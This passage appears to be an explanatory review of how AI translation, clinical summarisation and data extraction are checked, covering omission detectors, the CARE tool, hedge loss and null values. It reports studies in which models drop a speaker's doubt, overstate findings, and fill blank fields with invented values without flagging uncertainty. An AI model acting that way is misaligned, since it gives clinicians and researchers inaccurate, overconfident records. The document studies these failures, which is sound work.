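| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

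The quality estimator rated the translations too highly. Of the nine that carried at least a moderate risk, it gave only two its worst label and labelled another two fully consistent with the English. A sentence with one wrong number can otherwise be an excellent translation, so the mistake may barely change a score for the whole sentence. Back-translation shows the physician the number, and she knows what it should be.

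Quality estimates did better overall because they made physicians more confidently right about the good translations. That advantage could matter more in a real clinic, because Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose error-prone sentences, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. An earlier audit they cite found a risk of significant harm in 8% of Google Translate's Chinese sentences and 2% of its Spanish ones. When so few sentences are bad, a check that makes people doubt good ones creates a lot of needless work. A clinic could reasonably back-translate every sentence with a dose, a diagnosis or a warning, and use quality estimates to choose what else to check.

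Back-translation can also hide an error. If the software copied "once" into the Spanish instruction, it may copy the word back, and the English will look correct. The question-and-answer table would match too, because it takes one set of answers from the back-translation. A forced choice is even harder to catch with back-translation. If the software turns "Tuvo un infarto" into "She had a heart attack", a translation back into Spanish will probably give "Tuvo un infarto", the patient's exact words. To catch the error, the software would have to list, before it translates, the details that English requires and the Spanish doesn't supply, such as who "tuvo" refers to.

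### Highlights for professional translators

Professional translators can read the highlighted words, so highlights should help them more than they helped the people in the sharing experiment. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with 42 professionals. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, some saw xCOMET's, and some saw highlights on words the translation model was uncertain about. As a best case, the rest saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

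No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of them were slower with highlights on medical texts, by up to half their speed, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical texts led translators to make slow checks of terminology, while the problems in social media posts were mostly stylistic and quick to fix.

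Highlights also led translators into Italian to edit more, changing between 12% and 16% of the text rather than 5%. Translators into Dutch edited less with highlights, changing between 9% and 11% rather than 14%. The highlights seem to have prompted some of the Italian edits. Translators who saw the highlights changed 28% of the characters that xCOMET had marked, while those who didn't see them changed only 14% of the same characters. Counting every edit as a real error would therefore make the highlights look twice as precise as they were.

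The best evidence for highlights comes from 13 critical errors that the researchers planted, such as a reversed negation or an altered number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without. Yet most of those with highlights said they hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them a distraction. Even the best-case highlights were unpopular. There were only three translators per condition in each language, so the gain could be partly due to who was in which group. But even a modest gain in correcting numbers and negations may be worth some annoyance.

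In a later study, *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) measured how mentally demanding 12 annotators found it to mark translation errors in six languages, using either a spreadsheet or a purpose-built editor. Average mental demand was 4.10 with the spreadsheet and 4.17 in the editor without suggestions, but 2.67 when GPT-4o highlighted and explained possible errors. Each person marked only two sentences per condition, and the reported results don't cover whether the suggestions made anyone more accurate. Reviewers could find the work easier because the suggestions help them or because they stop looking for other errors.

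### What US health regulations require

In the United States, a physician who can't read Chinese may not rely on a reassuring quality score for important instructions. The regulation is part of the rules under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care and, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), covers virtually every organisation in the health system. The text is in the online Code of Federal Regulations, under eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It requires "a qualified human translator" to review a machine translation in any one of three situations:

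- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A dosage instruction clearly qualifies.

The requirement that a human translator review critical text still applies, and it was in the Code on 20 July 2026. A court ruled against other parts of the same rules in October 2025, but the US health department, HHS, explained in June 2026 that the ruling voided only provisions on gender identity and that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin. In July, HHS also ended liability for unintentional discrimination under its Title VI regulations, which implement a different civil rights law. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, notes that this change applies only to Title VI.

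It is less clear how far the regulation covers AI scribes. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes a description of machine translation as "text based", which may not fit a scribe that turns Spanish speech directly into an English note. The regulation also doesn't require the software to flag doubtful words, or the translator to record any changes.

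## How can a summary show what it left out and keep the source's own doubts?

Unlike a translation, a summary is meant to leave out most of the original, so only some omissions are worth reporting. An omission is worth reporting if the missing content is important and the summary doesn't cover it, even in other words. The patient's gout, which the clinic's note leaves out, meets both conditions. The doctor's "good morning" is also missing but isn't important, and "once daily" is important but already in the note.

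Which details are important depends on who will read the summary and why. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the importance of the same clinical details, and their grades agreed little more than by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models that followed a written rubric agreed more closely (0.66), although the models and the details were different. An organisation that wants software to find omissions should probably start by writing down what its records must contain.

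A reviewer who reads only the summary can question a wrong entry such as "Start diuretic", but can't tell from the clinic's clean note that a remark about gout was left out. To notice the omission, the doctor has to remember the remark or replay the recording, and replaying every visit would use up the time the summary saves.

### Why AI checkers miss omissions

The usual alternative is to have a second language model compare the note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues, who also conducted the census of three scribes, tested whether such checkers notice missing facts.

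The team needed notes with known gaps. The clinician-written notes in two public collections couldn't serve as a standard, because all 98 differed from their transcripts in at least one important way. So the team listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note until it contained them, and then deleted one fact to make a flawed copy. They made 298 copies with an omission and 202 with something added or altered. Eight versions of a checker then checked the notes. The versions differed in what the model was instructed to look for, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

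When the flawed copy contained an addition or alteration, the checkers scored it lower than the complete note in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When it contained an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. Even this result overstates how well they would do in a real clinic, where a checker has no complete copy for comparison. When they judged notes one at a time, the best of the scoring versions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be noise.

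According to Fox and colleagues, the difference arises because the model can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, but a missing one leaves no words to compare. Rewording the instructions, taking eight votes and letting an optimiser rewrite the prompt all failed to fix this. Some of these changes made the checkers flag more notes, including more that had nothing missing.

It helped to replace "is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions. In the pipeline that Fox and colleagues built, a model that hasn't seen the note lists the important facts in the transcript. A further check removes weak and duplicate facts, leaving about 38 per consultation, and grades each as critical, supporting or peripheral. The model then looks for each fact in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. For the clinic visit, one question would be whether the note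 records the patient's gout.

The optimiser had produced a prompt with much the same procedure, in which the model lists the facts and checks them all in a single call. This prompt worked only when the researchers let the model reason at length before answering. The last column below applies each method's rates to 1,000 notes, 150 of them with an omission, close to the share in the scribe census.

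| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Right flags and false alarms in 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring version, open question | 8.3% | 6.5% | 12 and 55 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 37 and 23 |
| Single prompt that lists facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 55 and 53 |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it flags a note only by scoring it below 10, so the reviewer has to search the whole transcript for what is missing. The pipeline identifies the missing fact and provides a supporting quotation. Neither finds most omissions overall. Among omissions graded critical, the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%.

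Asking for a separate answer on each fact helps more than supplying a list of facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary checker the list but still asked for one overall score, it ordered 63% of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. Asking for a yes-or-no answer on each fact raised this to 79%. Averaging those answers into a percentage loses most of the benefit, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so a reviewer would learn very little from a label reading "93% complete".

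The methods have three weaknesses that would matter in a clinic:

- **Facts that survive elsewhere.** Suppose gout is missing from the medical history, but the plan still mentions it as a reason to avoid diuretics. The pipeline caught none of 57 omissions of this kind and the single prompt caught 4. Less is lost in these cases, since anyone who reads the whole note can find the fact, but a doctor who checks only the history will not.
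- **Real notes.** On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of those that the census panel had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may have been right, because the panel was strict about what it counted as an error. With a new threshold set on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones. The researchers did not reset the pipeline's threshold.
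- **Inventions.** A list of facts from the transcript can't expose a fact that appears only in the note. The pipeline was worse than the ordinary checkers at spotting added and altered content, so a clinic that uses it needs a separate check for hallucinations.

Some evidence suggests that the pipeline's flags are useful despite the false alarms. It flagged 45 of the 87 real notes that had a verified omission. In 34 of those 45, it identified the fact that the panel had found missing, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

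### How CARE limits the share of omissions missed

A hospital may want to know how many omissions its checker will miss before relying on it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a tool that lets the hospital set a limit. CARE leaves the AI's summary as it is. It marks summary sentences that the source may not support, and it shows the reviewer source sentences that the summary seems to have omitted. It finds the omissions in three steps:

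1. A language model rates each source sentence as essential, relevant or not relevant. It does this five times, and the software counts the ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and averages them into an importance score.
2. The model rates five times whether the summary covers the sentence fully, partly or not at all. The software averages these ratings into a score that runs from 0 for fully covered to 1 for missing.
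3. The reviewer sees the sentence if both scores reach their thresholds.

For clinic conversations, the thresholds were 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for missing content. The remark about gout might score 0.9 for importance and 1 for missing content, so CARE would show it to the reviewer. "Good morning" would score 0 for importance and "once daily" would score 0 for missing content, so CARE would show neither. These settings are cautious, because CARE shows an important sentence even if only one of its five ratings is "partly covered".

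The thresholds come from calibration documents, which are earlier documents with known errors. In Bedi and colleagues' tests, a stronger model, GPT-5, labelled the errors, using a human-written summary as a guide to what was important.

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold from such documents so that the expected error on the next similar document stays within a set limit. CARE uses it to flag hallucinations, which need only one threshold. A document counts as a failure if it contains any hallucinated sentence that CARE didn't flag. If there are *n* calibration documents and *k* failures, the threshold is acceptable when (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the limit. Here is an invented example with 19 documents and a limit of 15%:

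| Flag sentences with a support score up to | Failures among 19 documents | (*k* + 1)/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5% |

The software would choose 0.5, which meets the limit with the fewest flags. The extra 1 counts the next document as a failure in advance. This is safe as long as the next document is of the same kind as the other 19, so that any of the 20 was equally likely to come last. If the hospital starts using CARE on much longer notes or in another specialty, the limit is no longer guaranteed and someone has to calibrate it again.

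CARE measures the share of omissions in each document that the reviewer would miss. If a summary has four omissions and the reviewer would see three, the loss is 25%. Calibration is harder here because CARE must choose among 441 combinations of two thresholds, and some might look safe on the calibration documents by luck. CARE therefore fixes the testing order before looking at the results, starting with combinations that show nearly everything. It stops at the first one it can't confirm as safe, then uses the confirmed combination that shows the fewest sentences. The chance that this combination exceeds the limit is at most 5%.

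That assurance takes at least 19 documents when the limit is 15%. Thresholds that missed every omission in 15% of documents would have a 5.4% chance of catching every omission in a sample of 18 documents (0.85¹⁸), but only a 4.6% chance in a sample of 19. Skipping part of the calibration is risky. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%.

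### The cost of a 15% limit

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of source, setting the limit at 15% each time:

| Source | Sentences in the source | Sentences shown | Average share of omissions missed | Documents with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 2 (26%) | 2.0% | 3% |
| Clinic conversations | 52 | 15 (29%) | 5.7% | 12% |
| Hospital notes | 115 | 71 (62%) | 10.4% | 63% |
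| All notes from an admission | 359 | 236 (66%) | 9.1% | 94% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 (72%) | 7.4% | 56% |

CARE stayed within the limit on all five. The work seems manageable for a clinic conversation, where the doctor reads 15 sentences instead of 52. For a whole hospital admission, she reads two-thirds of the source, and CARE still misses at least one omission in 94% of cases. This can happen within the limit because the limit applies to the average share of omissions missed, and a long admission can have dozens. But a hospital that is told "at most 15% missed" may not realise that nearly every long summary still has an omission that CARE missed.

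Most of the extra reading is probably unnecessary. In a sample of 16 hospital notes, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of the source sentences as omissions. If that share is typical, roughly three in four sentences that CARE shows for such notes are false alarms.

The limit also depends on whose judgment of importance the labels reflect. When two clinicians labelled 15 clinic conversations themselves, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. The sample is small, but it suggests that a hospital should calibrate CARE on labels from its own clinicians rather than from a model.

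### What three clinicians did with CARE's flags

Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians do 75 reviews, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. The clinicians read the source and the AI's summary, highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary.

| Share of omissions | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician or shown by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
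| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |

The rise to 79.0% is large, but that figure includes every omission CARE displayed, even those the clinician ignored. The clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences CARE showed them. Their own detection rose by ten points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Average review time was almost the same with CARE (11.3 minutes) as without it (11.4 minutes), which is less encouraging if the clinicians skimmed the 25 or so flags in each review instead of considering them.

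The finished summaries show little sign that the flags helped. A GPT-5 recheck of 70 of them showed that editing had cut the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The clinicians also edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that CARE had flagged and 58% of those it hadn't, so the flags don't seem to have guided those edits.

The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and the flags came from an earlier version of the tool. Without CARE, one clinician found 20% of the omissions, while the other two found 63% and 70%. The study gives reasonable evidence that CARE can show a reviewer omissions, but it is still unknown whether the signed record is more complete as a result.

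### When "probably" disappears

A summary can also drop a single word that affects how far a reader should trust a statement. One of CARE's worked examples is a conversation with a man who had gone to the emergency room short of breath. The doctor said "i think it was an exacerbation of your heart failure" and that he had "probably" eaten salty food, which made him retain fluid. The AI's summary gives the diagnosis as heart failure made worse "due to dietary indiscretion", with no sign of doubt. This sentence was rated fully supported all five times, and CARE treated the doctor's remark as covered. An earlier line in the same summary lists the salty food as something that "may have contributed", so the next doctor will find the same cause stated both as a possibility and as a fact.

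CARE missed the change because the sentence still gives the right diagnosis and cause. Checking software tends to miss dropped doubts in other settings too. In the tests for *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning research papers into policy briefs, leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported by the paper.

### How often summaries overstate

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a summary as broader than its source in three cases:

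- It turned a result about the people studied into a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It changed a past-tense result to the present tense.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion of one of these kinds. When asked only to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o produced such a conclusion in 65 of its summaries, Llama 3.3 in 89 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. Asking for accuracy often increased the number. ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80 and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries of full articles as in expert summaries of the same articles.

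The measure is strict, since it counts "the drug reduces pain" as broader than "the drug reduced pain", which some readers would see as only a difference in style. The models are also well out of date. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that the pattern may arise because language models seem to treat sweeping statements as more credible than people do.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five somewhat newer models on the narrower task of rewording single sentences, 397 from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Another model then judged which sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. In plain paraphrases of the radiology sentences, the certainty changed in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When the models rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed in up to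 75%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

The effect can build up with repeated paraphrasing. With one of the Claude 4.5 models, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A diagnosis that passes from a note to a referral letter to a discharge summary may be paraphrased several times. Asking the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them.

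The exact rates are uncertain because people agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The test also used mostly small models and no summaries. Still, both studies found the same tendency to overstate. Their results differ on whether it helps to remove the randomness from a model's word choice, so that it always picks the most probable word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that it made certainty changes more common. The studies used different tasks and models, so a developer would have to test this setting on the notes in question.

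Spoken doubt may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising transcripts removed more conversational hedges than it added formal ones. Doctors often use conversational hedges with patients, and a summariser that treats "I think" as a verbal habit, like "um", will delete the only sign that a diagnosis was tentative.

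### Do clinicians put the doubt back?

In the comparison of 62,811 AI-drafted note sections with the signed versions, clinicians' rewording made the text less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. The pattern was the same for both scribe products and for both primary care and specialists. It looks as though the drafts were too confident and the clinicians were correcting them.

The clinicians' replacements may contain more hedging terms simply because they are longer than the text they replaced, averaging 5.45 words per section instead of 3.8. The totals that Zhou and colleagues report work out to about three hedging terms per hundred words in both versions. The word list also includes 386 terms that signal uncertainty and only 46 that signal certainty, so almost any added detail is more likely to count as doubt than as confidence. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence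 that clinicians set out to restore lost hedges.

A closer reading of 200 notes from one of the same hospitals suggests that they seldom do. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits by hand and found that 29 of them (4.1%) changed how certain the text was. One example changes "due to" to "likely due to", which is the kind of edit the clinic's clean note needs. By comparison, 27.3% of the edits concerned medication. Without the recordings, nobody can tell whether the drafts had kept most of the doubts or the clinicians had failed to restore the missing ones.

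Clinicians also remove doubt in the notes they write. Fox and colleagues checked the public collections of clinician-written notes and found one note in which "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. An AI scribe trained on such notes may learn to do the same.

The remedy for omissions could work here too, though it would need testing. The software would list each claim the speaker qualified, with the qualifying words, and check each against the summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has suitable questions for this check, including whether the summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests". Asking them about one claim at a time would probably work better than asking about the whole note, because checkers handle open questions poorly.

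A summariser should also keep the speaker's own word for how sure they are where it can, because "probably" and "possibly" could lead the next doctor to order different tests. If there's no room for the hedge, it's better to leave out the claim. "Headaches; high blood pressure" is shorter than "Headaches due to high blood pressure", and it omits the doctor's guess about the cause rather than presenting it as a finding.

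### What a summary should disclose

Important facts that a checker finds missing belong in the summary itself. If the clinic's note omits the patient's gout, the scribe should add it rather than end the note with "this summary leaves out the patient's gout." The summary should disclose only omissions of material that the software couldn't use, or that the writer reasonably left out but somebody may later look for.

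Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that AI tools for scientific literature should report how much they removed and whether the reader can recover it. A general warning that "this summary may be incomplete" does neither, since it is true of every summary. Four kinds of disclosure would be more useful:

| What to disclose | Where the software can get it | In the clinic note |
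|---|---|---|
| Scope | The list of files it processed | "Covers this visit only; earlier records not used" |
| Unread or unusable parts | Error logs and transcript flags | "Amlodipine dose inaudible at 04:12" |
| Excluded topics | Source passages with no match in the summary | "Leaves out advice on diet, 07:10 to 09:00" |
| Withdrawn statements | A check on how each proposal ended | "Diuretic proposed, then dropped because of gout" |

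The line stating what a summary covers should come from the software's own list of files, not from the model's description of its work. If a program cuts a 300-page file to 200 pages to fit the model's input limit, the model cannot detect the missing pages and may well describe its output as a summary of the complete file. The program can print "pages 1 to 200 of 300" automatically. The line should also give the summary's purpose if that affected what was included. A summary for a heart specialist can reasonably leave out a skin rash, but a family doctor who reads it later should know why the rash isn't there.

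A summary needs to give the location of any part that was unread or unusable and, if possible, its subject. "Pages 41 to 43, laboratory results, unreadable" lets a doctor decide whether to ask for another copy, while "three pages unreadable" is of little help. Without such a note, a reader who finds no abnormal results in the summary may conclude that all the tests were normal.

A summary only needs to name a few broad topics it left out, because a list of every skipped remark would soon be as long as the transcript. The best ones to name are those readers would expect to find in such a record. If a visit note doesn't mention smoking, the doctor may never have asked, or the scribe may have left out the patient's answer. "Smoking discussed; details not included" tells readers that the topic came up, although a doctor might reasonably object that the scribe should have included the answer.

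**Withdrawn statements** are the hardest to get right, because the software has to follow the conversation to its end. A list of facts can mislead the checker. If a doctor proposes a diuretic and then drops the idea, "The doctor proposed a diuretic" is still true, so a checker may accept "Start diuretic" in the note as a match. The list should instead give the final status of each proposal, such as "diuretic: proposed, then dropped". A status check might also have caught the withdrawn thumb splint in the scribe census.

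Not every correction needs a mention. If the patient says her headaches began three weeks ago and then corrects herself to two, the note needs only "two weeks". The diuretic is worth mentioning because the reason for dropping it still applies and another doctor may well propose it again. In a police interview, the change may be the most important part, since a court may want to know that a witness first named one man and then another. The summary should therefore give both versions in order, with times.

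After an NHS clinic deletes the audio, the next doctor can see from the line about diet that the patient received some advice, but not what it was. The reviewer should look at the list of exclusions before she signs, while she can still move something from it into the note. If she decides that the diet advice matters, she can replace the disclosure with "advised to cut down on salt", which is shorter.

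## What should a data extractor return when the document does not say?

A summary can leave out a doubtful claim, but a database has a cell for every field, and something has to go in each one. Suppose the clinic reports its blood-pressure patients to a research registry. The registry supplies a schema, which lists each field and the type of value it takes, such as "amlodipine dose in milligrams" or "smoker, yes or no". An AI extractor reads the documents from each visit and fills in the fields. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this task, requires the extractor to return null, the database term for an empty value, wherever the document does not give a field's value.

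A guess is harder to spot in the registry than in the note. The doctor who reads "amlodipine 5 mg" in her own note may remember saying something else. In the registry, the guess is one "5" in a column of thousands, most of which came from prescriptions or clear recordings. The researcher who averages the column has never met the patients. Automatic checks for impossible values won't catch the guess either, because 5 mg is an ordinary dose.

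### Six kinds of gap in one record

Leaving the cell empty is safer than guessing, but the researcher still can't tell why it is empty. Two existing standards have codes for this. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, lets software attach a reason to an empty field, as HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* describes, and HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, publishes the list of reasons. Statistical agencies attach status codes to their figures under SDMX, a standard for exchanging official statistics. The European Environment Agency has a similar list for environmental data. Here is how six fields from the clinic visit, with some extra invented paperwork, would fit those codes:

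| Field | What the documents show | Value | FHIR reason | Closest statistical code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Nobody mentions smoking | Empty | Not asked, or unknown | L: not collected |
| Last blood test | The patient can't remember the date | Empty | Asked but unknown | O: missing, no further information |
| Amlodipine dose | A door slam drowns it out | Empty | Temporarily unknown, until the doctor replies | O |
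| Year of birth | 1968 in one letter, 1986 in another | Empty, with both years in a note | Unknown | O |
| Diuretic start date | The doctor dropped the diuretic | Empty | Not applicable | M: cannot exist |
| Preferred language | The visit was in Spanish | Spanish, marked as inferred | None, since there is a value | E: estimated |

The correct value for the smoking field depends on the extractor's source. If it has the whole recording and nobody mentions smoking, it should return "not asked". If it has only the signed note, which may omit the answer, it should return "unknown".

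FHIR has no code for an illegible or conflicting value, so both end up as "unknown". A researcher would want to treat them differently, because someone can resolve the two birth years by checking an identity document, while the muffled dose requires a call to the doctor. The extractor should store its own, more specific cause next to the standard code. It also needs to distinguish information missing from the document from a failure of its own software. FHIR has an "error" code for such failures. fut-infrastructure's *DataAbsentReason* (2023) defines the code as a system or workflow failure that makes the information unavailable. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes an extractor that reads case reports on sarcoma, a type of cancer. The extractor stores "unknown" or an empty list when the report doesn't mention something, and logs an error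 when three attempts fail to produce a valid answer.

For inferred values, the statistical codes are better than FHIR's, because they can mark a value that is present. SDMX also separates an estimate by the organisation that sends the data (E) from one by the organisation that receives it (I). If the clinic's extractor infers "Spanish", the code is E, and if the registry fills the gap later, it is I. The weak point is the default, because according to SDMX's *Version 2.3 of CL_OBS_STATUS Released*, users can assume that a figure without a code is "normal". An extractor that guesses and attaches no code is therefore in effect presenting the guess as a normal value.

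### How often models fill in blanks

*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 49 real handwritten maternity forms from South Africa, with instructions not to infer missing information. GPT-5.4 still filled in 6% of the fields that were blank on paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in 8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in 23%. When the models couldn't interpret a field, they left it blank, chose the nearest plausible answer or made something up, without flagging any doubt.

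The models filled in some fields almost every time they were blank. Averaged over seven of the models, the rate was 100% for the method used to estimate the due date, 98% for a family history of diabetes, 98% for a family history of tuberculosis and 96% for the mother's HIV status at her first visit. The prompt may partly explain the first three rates, because it told the models to write "0" if one of these boxes was empty or the answer was no. A model that followed this instruction would count as inventing a value if the answer key left the field blank. The instruction didn't cover HIV status, for which "unknown" was a permitted answer. These forms feed a registry that looks for links between medicines taken in pregnancy, especially HIV drugs, and outcomes such as stillbirth, so an invented HIV status could distort its main results.

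The "0" rule would distort the data even with a perfect model. Suppose 500 of 1,000 women answer the question about diabetes in the family, and 100 say yes. The rate among those who answered is 20%, but if the extractor records every blank as "no", the database shows 10%.

A model can also score very well on a test that ignores blank fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested extraction from bank cheques, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the real dates. However, it returned 686 false dates along with the 304 correct ones. All these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may leave more fields blank.

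Data extraction is harder in systematic reviews, because reviewers have to copy hundreds of results from trial reports into one table. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives one example, chosen to show the problem, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a single pass, filled in a table of 12 patient subgroups from a cancer trial. Eight rows had at least one error and two rows were missing. *EviSearch* (2026) reports a broader test on prostate cancer trials, with 133 fields for each publication. A single pass got 89.0% of the values right, and a system with two extraction agents and a second reading got 91.7%.

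EviSearch also selected 15.6% of the values for people to check, and their corrections raised accuracy to 95.2%. If they corrected every error in the selected values, about 23% of those values were wrong and the selection caught 42% of all the errors. Those flags would be useful, but the other 58% of errors would still have gone into the review unchecked.

### Reading a bad scan

On a degraded page, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) can write the likeliest text, as Whisper does with a slamming door. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five such models with two traditional character-recognition systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered individual characters, every model's output moved further from the printed text than either traditional system's did, in both languages. *Do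 VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) calls this silent rewriting and attributes it to the same knowledge of language that makes the models good readers.

The usual measure of accuracy, character error rate (CER), can hide the problem. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, argues that good benchmark scores may partly reflect skill at predicting language rather than at reading unclear text. CER also treats all characters alike. If a model's only error on a page of 2,000 characters is reading "15 mg" as "5 mg", its error rate is 0.05%.

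Going back to traditional software doesn't solve the problem for handwriting. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted scores from scanned memory tests. GPT-5.4-mini reached 88% accuracy when it read the scans directly, but only 28% when it worked from the output of a traditional program. About 14% of its remaining errors were numbers that weren't on the page.

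The traditional program is better used to check whether the part of the page a value came from was legible. A developer can test the result with a benchmark such as the one in *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), which contains identity cards, invoices and prescriptions that were artificially blurred or covered, with labels showing which parts are still reliable.

### A confidence score for each field

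In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested several ways to predict which fields GPT-4o had extracted wrongly from business invoices. GPT-4o got about 27% of the fields wrong.

| Signal | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier trained on legibility and text matches | 0.896 |
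| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.928 |

According to Kumar, the results at the top are poor because most of the errors come from the document. A model can give a high probability to the most likely reading of a smudge, as it can with muffled speech. But much of the improvement comes from training a classifier on examples of correct and incorrect fields, whichever signal it uses. The test covered only 267 fields, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

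Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields with the highest scores, which can't be right. Only 73.3% of all the fields were correct, so even with a perfect ranking, accuracy on that 80% would be at most 91.6% (73.3/80). The abstract attributes the 99.1% to "the top confidence band", which may be a much smaller group. A company that relied on that figure to skip human review for 80% of its invoice fields would let in many more errors than it expected.

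Scores can also be too low for one type of document and too high for another. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract items such as drug names and conditions from 1,000 US drug labels. A second model judged 97.7% of the items fully correct, and GPT-4.1's scores were mostly too low. On 100 chest X-ray reports, its scores were too high. A hospital that used drug labels to choose its threshold would accept too many errors from X-ray reports.

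Shrestha and Kim then used conformal risk control, the approach behind CARE, to limit the share of wrong items among those the software accepts without review. With a 5% limit and one threshold for all the drug labels, the software accepted everything, because only 2.3% of the items were wrong overall. It even accepted the section on use in children, where only 74.3% of items were right. When each section had its own threshold, the software sent every item from the children's section to a person, along with 59.8% of drug interactions and 41.5% of contraindications. A registry should therefore set a separate threshold for each field, because a large, easy field can keep the overall error rate low even when a small one is unreliable.

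On the X-ray reports, with a 10% limit, the software sent back 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items but only 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's. The two models were similarly accurate, but Llama's scores separated right items from wrong ones better. When each type of finding had its own threshold, the software rejected every finding that either model had labelled "uncertain". GPT-4.1 was right about only 30.5% of those. These findings come from phrases such as "cannot exclude", so the extractor was least reliable where the radiologist had expressed doubt.

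The 10% limit didn't quite hold, even though Shrestha and Kim describe it as a guarantee. For the X-ray reports, 12.4% of the items accepted from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those accepted from Llama were wrong. This is probably because Shrestha and Kim chose the threshold that just met the limit on half of the data, without the safety margin that CARE adds for the next document.

Field scores cannot reveal a record that the extractor skipped. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those over 50 pages. The models that failed on long documents mostly dropped whole records instead of misreading them. Checking the output against a count of the rows in the source, where one is available, would catch these omissions.

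### Links to the source passage

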